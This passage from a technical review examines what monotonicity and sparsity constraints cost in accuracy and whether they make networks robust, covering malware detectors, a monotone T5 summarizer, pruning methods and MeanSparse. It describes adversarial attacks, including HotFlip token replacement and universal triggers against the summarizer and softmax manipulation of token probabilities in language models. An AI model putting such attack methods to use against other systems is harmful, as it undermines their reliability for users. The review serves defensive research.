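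They also constructed a monotone function of d inputs for which the gap is exponential. An unrestricted threshold network can approximate it with a number of units that grows like a power of d, but a monotone network needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some fixed α above 0, to get within 1/2 of the correct value everywhere. The function comes from the theory of logic circuits, where banning NOT gates can make a circuit exponentially larger even if the function it computes is monotone. These worst cases show that a monotone network can fail at a monotone task because it is too small, but they don't show that malware detection or summarization needs such large networks.

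The constraint can even help when an input really does have a one-way effect. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that using monotonicity in training can improve model quality on real datasets. Accuracy also depends on how the network is built and trained. On a heart disease dataset where 2 of the 13 inputs must have a monotone effect, Sartor and colleagues report 75% accuracy for an older monotone design and 94% for their own, though both networks obey the constraint. Even the newer design may be less accurate than the constraint allows. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network trained with a softer method fitted the data more closely than Sartor and colleagues' design and still showed no violations of monotonicity on a dense grid of test points.

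### Malware detectors

Monotonicity suits malware detection because an attacker can easily add harmless code, text or library calls to a program, but removing something that the malware relies on may break it. Suppose a detector adds 3 for a feature typical of ransomware, subtracts 1 for each feature typical of office software, and raises an alarm at a score of 2. A piece of ransomware scores 3, but if its author adds two office features, it scores 1 and passes. If the weights can't be negative, the office features get a weight of 0, and the ransomware still scores 3 after they are added.

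If an attacker can only raise the inputs or leave them unchanged, nothing the attacker does can lower a monotone score. This guarantee holds however much the attacker adds, whereas a Lipschitz certificate covers only changes up to a stated size. But the detector can't treat a feature as evidence that a suspicious-looking program is harmless if anyone could add that feature.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to more than a million programs. They considered how an attacker could easily change each feature used by an earlier detector. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000. The detector can still use some evidence that a program is harmless, such as a trusted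 digital signature. A malware author can easily remove a signature but can hardly obtain one from Microsoft, so the detector treats the absence of a trusted signature as a warning sign.

The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. These figures are averages over five test dates, and the gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 points across them. The two detectors differ in both their features and their classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 12.7-point loss comes from monotonicity itself.

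Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by raising an alarm whenever either the monotone or the ordinary detector did. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes can't evade it. The ordinary detector added the other 17 percentage points, which remain open to attack. In late 2018, Microsoft also began running monotone models alongside the ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus software. The company reports that the monotone models detect less malware overall, but that one of them blocks malware that would otherwise get through on about 200,000 devices a month.

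Microsoft also describes attackers who impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. A detector that treats any valid certificate as evidence that a file is harmless is vulnerable to this attack, so the guarantee depends on correct assumptions about what an attacker can add.

### What the guarantee costs on ordinary files

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can add unlimited material. The experiments covered two malware detectors and a spam filter trained on two collections of email. One of the malware detectors was MalConv, a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input.

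| Detector | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, non-negative (%) | Evasion, ordinary (%) | Evasion, non-negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Short byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |

Monotonicity lowers accuracy on clean data by 4.4 to 13.9 points. In MalConv, almost all of the loss came from missed malware. The network caught 88.8% of malicious files, down from 97.2%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The ordinary detectors were very easy to evade. For example, adding seven well-chosen words got every message past the 2006 spam filter.

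The 0.6% of files that evaded the constrained MalConv did so because of padding. MalConv extends every file to a fixed length with a special value, and the network had learned to treat this value as weak evidence of malware, probably because malicious files in the training set tended to be shorter. Adding a section to a file replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. Although the attacker had only added bytes to the file, this removed a feature from the network's input. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which appending bytes also evaded this model.

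Non-negative weights protected image classifiers much less, where an attacker can make each pixel lighter or darker. Fleshman and colleagues constrained only the last layers, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and they acknowledge that attacks stronger than the ones they measured defeat these networks. They also had to replace softmax, because it lets an attacker make "cat" less probable without lowering its score, by raising the score for "potato". Language models use softmax to turn token scores into probabilities, so an attacker can make a token less probable in the same way.

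### Fitting the constraint to the features

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotone function of suitable features. For example, if a robust detector outputs 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so its own output is a feature that an attacker can't lower. Monotonicity therefore needn't reduce accuracy any more than robustness itself does, provided that somebody finds the right features. The proof obtains them from an existing robust detector, so it gives little help in finding a new one.

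Unsuitable features can make the constraint harmful. Gimenez and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random harmless one. On EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, making a neural network monotone lowered its AUC from 91.6% to 87.4%. The share of detected malware that was still detected under all eight attacks also fell, from 82.0% to 71.5%. Some EMBER features record the proportion of bytes with a certain value, and an attacker can lower that proportion by adding other bytes. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have the value, adding 1,000 bytes with other values lowers the proportion from 10% to 5%.

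They then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce. With these features, no attack got past either the monotone network or the ordinary one. The constraint therefore added a guarantee but did not improve robustness in these tests, and it lowered the AUC from 89.9% to 69.0%. They got a better result by using example attacks to help train a linear layer that transforms the EMBER features before passing them to the monotone part. This network had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood attacks on 96.0% of the malware.

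*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces the accuracy loss by constraining less of the network. Neural detectors for Android malware usually turn each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a vector and add the vectors. If a suspicious feature gives (3, 0) and a harmless one gives (−1, 2), the sum is (2, 2), so the harmless feature weakens the evidence in the first position. The paper's detector, MalSets, instead takes the largest value in each position, which gives (3, 2). Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. MalSets can therefore use an unconstrained network to compute the vectors, and only the last layer needs non-negative weights.

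They tested four kinds of detector on 30 months of apps from Google Play. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code. They scored each detector by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and R is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

| Kind of detector | F1, unconstrained (%) | F1, monotone (%) | Clean cost (points) |
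|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| Neural network with sums (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 |
| Neural network with maxima (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |

The attack got more than 96% of detected malware past each unconstrained detector and none past the monotone ones. MalSets also has a text encoder that lets it use features missing from the training data. This improves its performance in general and reduces a problem specific to monotone detectors. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used all features.

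Constraining only the output layer of DeepDrebin to be monotone lowered F1 by 20 points, to 17.5%. The attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached the output layer.

### A monotone summarization model

Cooper and colleagues also constrained only part of a network. They started from T5-small, a pretrained transformer with about 60 million parameters. It has six encoder blocks, which process the article, and six decoder blocks, which produce the summary. About 24 million of the parameters belong to the feed-forward sublayers, which they replaced with

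F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah).

The vector h contains 512 numbers that represent one token. Multiplying h by the fixed matrix A gives p coordinates, s = Ah, one for each of p chosen directions. Each direction should correspond to some aspect of meaning. A small monotone network g, which has non-negative weights, takes s as its input. The matrix A⁺ turns g(s) back into a vector of 512 numbers, and multiplying that vector by A recovers g(s). The sublayer adds this vector to h, which changes s to s + g(s). Because g is monotone, raising one coordinate can't lower another.

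Cooper and colleagues suggest finding the directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts in which one makes a stronger statement than the other. For example, one prompt might mention a drug's side effects and the other its severe side effects. They don't state which directions they used in the experiments, or how many. If p is less than 512, g has no access to the rest of h, and this separate restriction could also lower performance.

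The design relies on attention to handle negation, much as a monotone network can compute exclusive-or when given the extra inputs 1 − a and 1 − b. Cooper and colleagues compare the design to a logic circuit that has NOT gates only at its inputs.

The baseline was the same pretrained T5-small with its ordinary feed-forward sublayers. Both models trained on about 150,000 examples from three summarization datasets. The weights of g started close to zero, so at first the new sublayers left their inputs almost unchanged instead of transforming them as the pretrained sublayers did. As a result, the monotone model's loss began at 4.97, compared with 2.94 for the baseline.

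By the end of training, the validation loss was 2.54 for the monotone model and 2.21 for the baseline, which correspond to typical probabilities of 7.9% and 11.0% for the correct next token. Cooper and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrower range of functions the constrained network can represent. Training may also have ended too early to make up for the poor start, although progress had slowed by then.

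### Summaries with and without attacks

This table gives the scores on CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, two collections of news articles with reference summaries, using 200 articles from each.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-2 | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L | XSUM ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | 32.6 | 11.9 | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 30.9 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
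| Monotone | 29.6 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 12.9 |

With clean inputs, the monotonic model scores 0.8 ROUGE-L points lower than the baseline on CNN/DailyMail and 0.4 points lower on XSUM, though it is uncertain whether such small differences on 200 articles are real. The relative loss on CNN/DailyMail is 3.2% in ROUGE-L but 7.8% in ROUGE-2.

The monotone model scores 2.4 ROUGE-L points below the pretrained model on CNN/DailyMail, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 1.6 of those points. The training data contained no CNN/DailyMail articles, and fine-tuning also lengthened the summaries to an average of 74 to 76 tokens, compared with 57 for the pretrained model. Extra words that don't match the reference lower the precision part of ROUGE-L.

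The main attack was a version of HotFlip that replaces whole tokens at the five positions where the loss gradient is largest. Cooper and colleagues ran it on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Average relative increase in loss (%) | Average absolute increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | 69 | 21.3 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 63 | 16.2 | 0.35 |
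| Monotone | 19 | 5.2 | 0.14 |

The paper's abstract compares the monotone model's 19% with the pretrained model's 69%. The baseline's 63% is a better comparison because the baseline had the same fine-tuning as the monotone model.

The paper defines a successful attack as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10% when it describes the method, but as one that raises the loss by more than 10% in the results section. The figures for average damage fit the second definition. The baseline's loss rose by an average of 0.35, or 16.2%, which implies a starting loss of about 2.2, close to its validation loss. The same calculation gives about 2.7 for the monotone model, so a successful attack has to raise its loss by roughly 0.27, compared with 0.22 for the baseline. This favours the monotone model slightly, but it can't explain most of the difference, since the absolute increase in loss was also 60%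 smaller. A higher loss means that the model assigns a lower probability to the reference summary, but the summary it produces isn't necessarily worse.

Cooper and colleagues also tried universal triggers, short token sequences meant to harm a model's performance when placed before any article. They optimized the triggers on 80 examples and tested them on 120 others. The loss rose by 0.97% for the pretrained model, 0.89% for the baseline and 0.73% for the monotone model. The triggers hardly worked on any model, so this test gives almost no information about the effect of monotonicity, and the researchers draw no strong conclusion from it.

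### Weaker gradients as an explanation

Cooper and colleagues propose that the HotFlip result occurs because monotone sublayers weaken the gradients that HotFlip uses. The malware guarantee can't explain the result, because replacing a token raises some entries of its vector and lowers others, and attention can turn an increase into a decrease before it reaches a monotone sublayer.

For a network g with two layers, the slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs are the entries of

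W₂ × D × W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ contain the non-negative weights and D contains the slopes of the activation functions. Suppose that g has a single sigmoid unit and both weights are 1. If the unit's weighted sum is 0, the slope of g is 0.25, but if the sum is 6, the slope is only 0.0025. The unit is then saturated and adds almost nothing to the gradient. Because the weights are non-negative, raising any coordinate can only push the sum further up, so the unit stays saturated. If this happened to many units, HotFlip would have less information about which tokens to replace.

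The effect is limited because the sublayer outputs s + g(s). Saturation removes only g's contribution to the gradient, and the rest still passes through the residual connection. In the example, the total slope falls only from 1.25 to 1.0025. A token replacement can also lower some coordinates, which may return a saturated unit to the steep part of the curve.

The argument requires an activation function whose slope approaches zero for large positive inputs, as the sigmoid's does. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input and zero only for negative ones, so raising the coordinates can move a unit out of the flat region but never into it. The original T5 uses ReLU. The paper's appendix lists training and generation settings but not the activation function in g. If g uses ReLU, the proposed mechanism doesn't apply. In that case g could also represent only convex functions, whereas the paper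 cites Daniels and Velikova's theorem to argue that monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function.

Cooper and colleagues don't report how many units were saturated or how large the gradients were, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Measuring both during the attacks would test it directly. Even if it is correct, weaker gradients might only keep HotFlip from finding damaging replacements, without making those replacements less harmful.

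The paper also says that monotone models are more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, but none of its experiments test this. They use T5-small as a summarization model with no training to refuse requests, and both attacks were designed to raise its loss on summaries of ordinary articles.

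## What does sparsity cost, and does it make a network more robust?

Researchers use "sparsity" to mean removing weights, letting only a few units in a layer stay active, or cancelling small deviations in a network's features. In image classifiers, removing nine-tenths of the weights often lowers accuracy by only a few points if the pruning procedure takes attacks into account, but heavier pruning usually lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Keeping few units active seemed to add a lot of robustness until researchers tried better attacks. Cancelling small deviations adds about two points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but only in networks that adversarial training has already made robust.

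### Why fewer weights might help

The usual way to prune a network is to train it, set the smallest weights to zero, and then train the rest a little longer. A linear classifier shows why this might make a model harder to attack. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the score can shift by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one weight of 2 and 100 weights of 0.02, that sum is 4. Pruning the small weights halves it, so the attack can shift the score only half as far. But if the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the maximum shift depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights, which falls only from 2.01 to 2.

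*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives this difference and reports observing it in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Pruning also discards whatever the small weights contributed to accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, thousands of weak features together gave the best prediction. Pruning the weights on those features would remove both the attacker's target and the extra accuracy.

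Guo and colleagues proved that randomly pruning more weights from a network with several layers lowers, on average, an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant near a given input. The proof holds the surviving weights fixed. Training after pruning can enlarge them, so the result doesn't guarantee that a pruned network is less sensitive in practice.

In their experiments, moderate pruning increased robustness, but heavy pruning reversed the gain. They also tested two extremely sparse digit classifiers from earlier work. A small network with 98.2% sparsity had 38.2% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 26.6% for the dense version, but the average change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11. A convolutional network with 99.1% sparsity did worse than its dense version on both measures. Robustness sometimes began to fall before clean accuracy did, so a designer who watches only clean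 accuracy may prune too far.

These networks had no adversarial training, and the attacks were weak by later standards, so such a gain may mean only that a simple attack works less well.

### Robust networks need capacity

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with fewer filters in every layer. They also pruned filters from a full-width network during adversarial training, which uses attacked images. Their method pulls the weights towards a sparse copy, which it repeatedly updates by keeping only the filters with the largest weights. This table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, after the slash, robust accuracy at 8/255.

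| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training from scratch (%) | Pruned from full width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.80 / 0 | 82.71 / 49.31 | – |
| 1/2 | 93.11 / 0 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 1/4 | 91.93 / 0 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 1/8 | 87.05 / 0 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| 1/16 | 84.23 / 0 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 |

Shrinking the network to a sixteenth of its width lowers clean accuracy by 10.6 points under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, it lowers clean accuracy by 25.6 points and robust accuracy by 14.9 points. This fits the idea that a robust classifier needs more capacity than one that is merely accurate. The ordinarily trained networks have no robust accuracy at any width, so making a network smaller doesn't by itself protect it against this attack.

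Pruning gives better results than training a network of the same size from scratch, so some of the loss comes from training. The clearest case is a tiny digit classifier that reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training from scratch left it at 11.35%, no better than giving the same answer every time. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with ten runs each, and almost every run failed. Yet pruning a network eight times as wide down to the same size gave 97.31% clean and 92.16% robust accuracy. The failure was therefore an optimization error, as defined earlier: the small network could represent a good robust function, but training from scratch didn't find it.

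### Choosing which weights to remove

Small weights are not necessarily the least important ones for robustness. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore choose which weights to remove based on the loss on attacked images. They first train a dense network on these images, then freeze its weights and give each one an importance score. The network makes its predictions using only the weights with the highest scores, and training adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss. They then discard the low-scoring weights and train the remaining ones. The initial scores are proportional to the weights because random initial scores gave much worse results.

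The next table compares HYDRA with removing the smallest weights. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, at an attack size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The dense baselines also had adversarial training, so the differences measure only the accuracy lost to sparsity.

| Network and method | Dense (%) | 90% sparse (%) | 95% sparse (%) | 99% sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
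| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, HYDRA | 82.7 / 51.9 | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, smallest weights | 82.7 / 51.9 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, HYDRA | 60.2 / 32.0 | not reported | 47.1 / 21.4 | 31.5 / 13.0 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, smallest weights | 60.2 / 32.0 | not reported | 45.0 / 19.6 | 24.8 / 9.8 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning with HYDRA lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points at 90% sparsity, 3.8 at 95% and 9.5 at 99%. Robust accuracy falls by nearly the same amounts (2.4, 3.2 and 10.2 points). The losses are much larger on ImageNet, where 95% sparsity lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 points and removes a third of the robust accuracy. A sparsity level that does little damage on one dataset can therefore do serious damage on another, probably because the harder task needs more of the network's weights.

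Moderate pruning sometimes improves both clean and robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also pruned networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that produces proofs of robustness. Pruning the larger of two such networks to 90% sparsity raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.0% to 59.1% and its certified robust accuracy at 2/255 from 45.5% to 47.0%. A weak attack can't explain the gain in certified accuracy, which is based on proofs. At 99% sparsity, clean accuracy fell to 47.7% and certified accuracy to 39.4%.

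Such gains probably arise partly because sparsity reduces overfitting. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that suitable sparsity narrows the gap between an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on training pictures and on test pictures, while clean and robust accuracy stay competitive. Moderate pruning may therefore lower generalization error by more than it raises approximation error.

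Sehwag and colleagues also removed half the weights of an ordinarily trained VGG-16 without changing the others. This raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5%. But they used attacked images to choose which weights to keep, which is itself a form of adversarial training, so the gain doesn't show that having fewer weights makes a network robust.

### The same networks under a stronger test

Papers on pruning have used different networks, sparsities and attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods that try to keep pruned networks robust, and used AutoAttack to retest those with usable code. Where the original papers had used a weaker attack, the new robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. Some of these comparisons are between slightly different sparsities, so the gaps are approximate.

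For some methods, they also tested the dense networks before pruning them. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy first. R-ADMM is Ye and colleagues' method, used here to remove single weights instead of filters.

| Method | Dense (%) | 90% sparse (%) | 95% sparse (%) | 99% sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
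| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| R-ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |

All twelve pruned networks are less robust than the dense ones they came from, but seven have higher clean accuracy. At 99% sparsity, HARP gains 1.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.0 points of robust accuracy. The training that follows pruning may have shifted the balance towards clean accuracy. At the same sparsity, PwoA loses 5.0 points of clean accuracy and 20.5 points of robust accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy don't always move together, so a small loss of clean accuracy, or even a gain, is little guide to how robustness has changed.

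The pattern has exceptions. In the same benchmark, pruning a VGG-16 to 90% sparsity with HYDRA raised its robust accuracy from 42.78% to 43.81%, and several pruned networks improved on SVHN. However, Piras and colleagues had trouble training some networks on SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on how a method distributes the remaining weights across layers. HARP and FlyingBird, a method from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, both choose a separate sparsity for each layer, and they were the only two methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. The simple rule of removing the smallest weights also works better when sparsity varies by layer. At 99% sparsity, it gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 30.04% with equal sparsity in every layer and 36.98% when each layer's sparsity was set by a formula that takes little compute. Part of the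 loss attributed to sparsity therefore comes from pruning the wrong layers.

Removing whole filters usually lowers accuracy more than removing the same share of single weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 had 83.38% clean accuracy with weight pruning and 77.88% with filter pruning. Filter pruning is more useful in practice because it leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, while the scattered zeros left by weight pruning need special support. The more accurate of two equally sparse networks may therefore be slower.

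### Keeping only the strongest units active

A layer's outputs can be sparse even if all its weights are nonzero. In k-winners-take-all, a layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a different set of units may be active for each input. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed this as a replacement for ReLU.

Suppose a layer outputs (0.90, 0.51, 0.50) and keeps only the k = 2 largest values. It passes on (0.90, 0.51, 0). If a tiny change to the input raises the third value to 0.52, the layer passes on (0.90, 0, 0.52). If the next layer applies weights of 1, 3 and −3, its result jumps from 2.43 to −0.66. Such a network has no Lipschitz bound, because an arbitrarily small change can cause a jump of fixed size.

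Xiao and colleagues wanted the jumps to be so frequent that an attacker could learn almost nothing from the gradient at one point about the network's behaviour nearby. Training still works because a small change to the weights alters the set of active units for only a few training examples at a time.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU had 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy. With 20% of units active, these figures were 81.4% and 47.4%, and with 10% active they were 78.9% and 50.7%. Compared with ReLU, keeping 10% of units active thus appeared to lower clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raise robust accuracy by 7.1. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 14.2. When fewer than about 10% of units were active, both accuracies dropped sharply.

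One result from Xiao and colleagues already gave reason for doubt. They also attacked the CIFAR-10 models with examples made on a different network, which doesn't require useful gradients from the models being attacked. Under these attacks, the adversarially trained network with 10% of units active was only 2.4 points better than the ReLU network.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, including k-winners-take-all, with attacks tailored to each. An attacker who can't use the gradient can instead query the network and work from its output scores. The gain from k-winners-take-all had depended on gradient masking, which made the damaging inputs harder to find but didn't remove them.

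Adding adversarial training didn't settle whether sparsity makes a network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues use k-winners-take-all as one of three examples of why adversarial training needs a strong attack. If the attack can't find damaging inputs, the network doesn't learn to resist them, and many defenses combined with adversarial training turn out less robust than adversarial training alone. The monotone summarization model's resistance to HotFlip may also reflect the attack's failure to find damaging inputs.

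### Cancelling small deviations

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds sparsity to a network after training. It passes the training images through the network once and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel before each activation function. The network then replaces any value within α × σ of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged.

With μ = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, for example, every value between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. Moving a value from 0.35 to 0.47 therefore has no effect, but an attacker can still change the result by pushing it past 0.5. The operation makes the deviations from the mean sparse, rather than the values themselves. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can exploit small changes in them. They add the operation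 after training because its gradient is zero within that range, which would interfere with learning.

They applied it to the leading robust models in RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack.

| Dataset and attack limit | Clean accuracy before → after (%) | Robust accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 95.54 → 95.49 | 84.97 → 87.28 |
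| CIFAR-100, each pixel value | 75.22 → 75.17 | 42.67 → 44.78 |
| ImageNet, each pixel value | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 |

The operation lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.06 points in each of these models. This loss comes on top of the accuracy the networks had already lost through adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the first model in the table 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

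Whether the trade-off is favourable depends on α. In one ImageNet network, setting α to 0.25 raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack from 52.24% to 53.92% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.58% to 72.82%. Setting α to 0.5 lowered both well below the original network's levels, to 43.06% under attack and 61.78% on clean images.

MeanSparse's gains could come just from hiding gradients, as they did with k-winners-take-all. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients inside the band, so they tried an attack that uses no gradients on a small CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under that attack still rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α = 0.2. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes MeanSparse would cancel. Under this attack, the original network had 51.56% accuracy and the modified one had 53.56%.

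These tests make it less likely that masking explains the whole gain. However, the adaptive attack was not very strong, since the standard gradient attack reduced the same modified network's accuracy to 50.37%, about three points lower than the adaptive attack did. An attack that combined the strengths of both might remove more of the gain.

MeanSparse does little for a network without adversarial training. In an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, setting α to 0.35 raised accuracy from 49.09% to 56.36% under attacks of size 1/255, but at 4/255 the network was still wrong on almost every picture. MeanSparse can block some of the weaknesses that remain after adversarial training, but it can't replace that training.

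### Sparse language models

All these robustness results concern image classifiers, so they don't establish how sparsity affects attacks on text. The loss of capability that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse language models is hard to interpret because they held the total number of weights fixed, so greater sparsity also meant fewer nonzero weights. Going from 99% to 99.9% sparsity, for instance, removes nine-tenths of the remaining nonzero weights. The loss could come from having fewer nonzero weights or from the difficulty of training a sparse network. Comparing the sparse model with a smaller dense one that has the same number of nonzero weights would help to separate the two causes, and attacking both models would show whether sparsity affected robustness.

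## Against which model should the loss be measured?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training and 20 million generated images to train a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network. RobustBench lists it with 92.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.31% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its loss of clean accuracy can look large, small or negative, depending on which model it is compared with.

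| Compared with | Clean accuracy of that model (%) | Apparent loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model on a public leaderboard | 99.50 | 7.1 |
| Median ordinary model on that leaderboard | 98.90 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, originally published figure | 96.0 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench figure | 94.78 | 2.3 |
| Robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 | 87.50 | −4.9 (a gain) |

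### Robust models and their ordinary counterparts

Papers on robust models usually leave out the accuracy of an ordinary model, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost. For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with several ordinary ones. The best and median ordinary models come from the Papers with Code leaderboards. The year-matched model is the best one published up to the year of the robust model. The architecture-matched model is an ordinary network with the same or a similar design, and its accuracy comes from published results. The table gives the average accuracy loss in points.

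| Threat model | Robust models | Best | Year-matched best | Median | Matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, comparing networks with the same architecture reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 8.5. The other 9.4 points separate ordinary networks with that architecture from the record holder, so they would exist without adversarial training. Comparing models from the same year changes the gap little because the ordinary records are old. The CIFAR-10 record of 99.5%, for example, dates from 2020.

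These averages also mix old and new methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average only 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, while a small network designed for proofs of robustness is 54.8 points below it.

Many of the architecture matches are approximate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, all in the CIFAR comparisons, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same network and used a related network's accuracy instead. For example, Bunzel assigns the very large WideResNet-70-16 the 95.34% accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8, which is lower than the 96.0% of the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. This probably understates the loss for large networks. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 average covers only ten models.

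The leaderboards have problems too. The CIFAR ones have only 20 to 22 entries each. The ImageNet one ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%, partly because it includes models trained on only a few examples of each class, so its median doesn't represent a typical choice. Some figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables agree with RobustBench, so they are the better guide.

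### Which baseline answers which question

A matched baseline isolates the effect of the constraint, but even VanillaBench's exact matches ensure only that the architecture is the same, so the data and training budget may differ. The robust network in the first example trained on 20 million generated pictures, while RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 had no extra data. Generated pictures can also bring in information from a larger dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a 1-Lipschitz model that used a million generated pictures, which its developers had filtered with a network trained on 940 million images.

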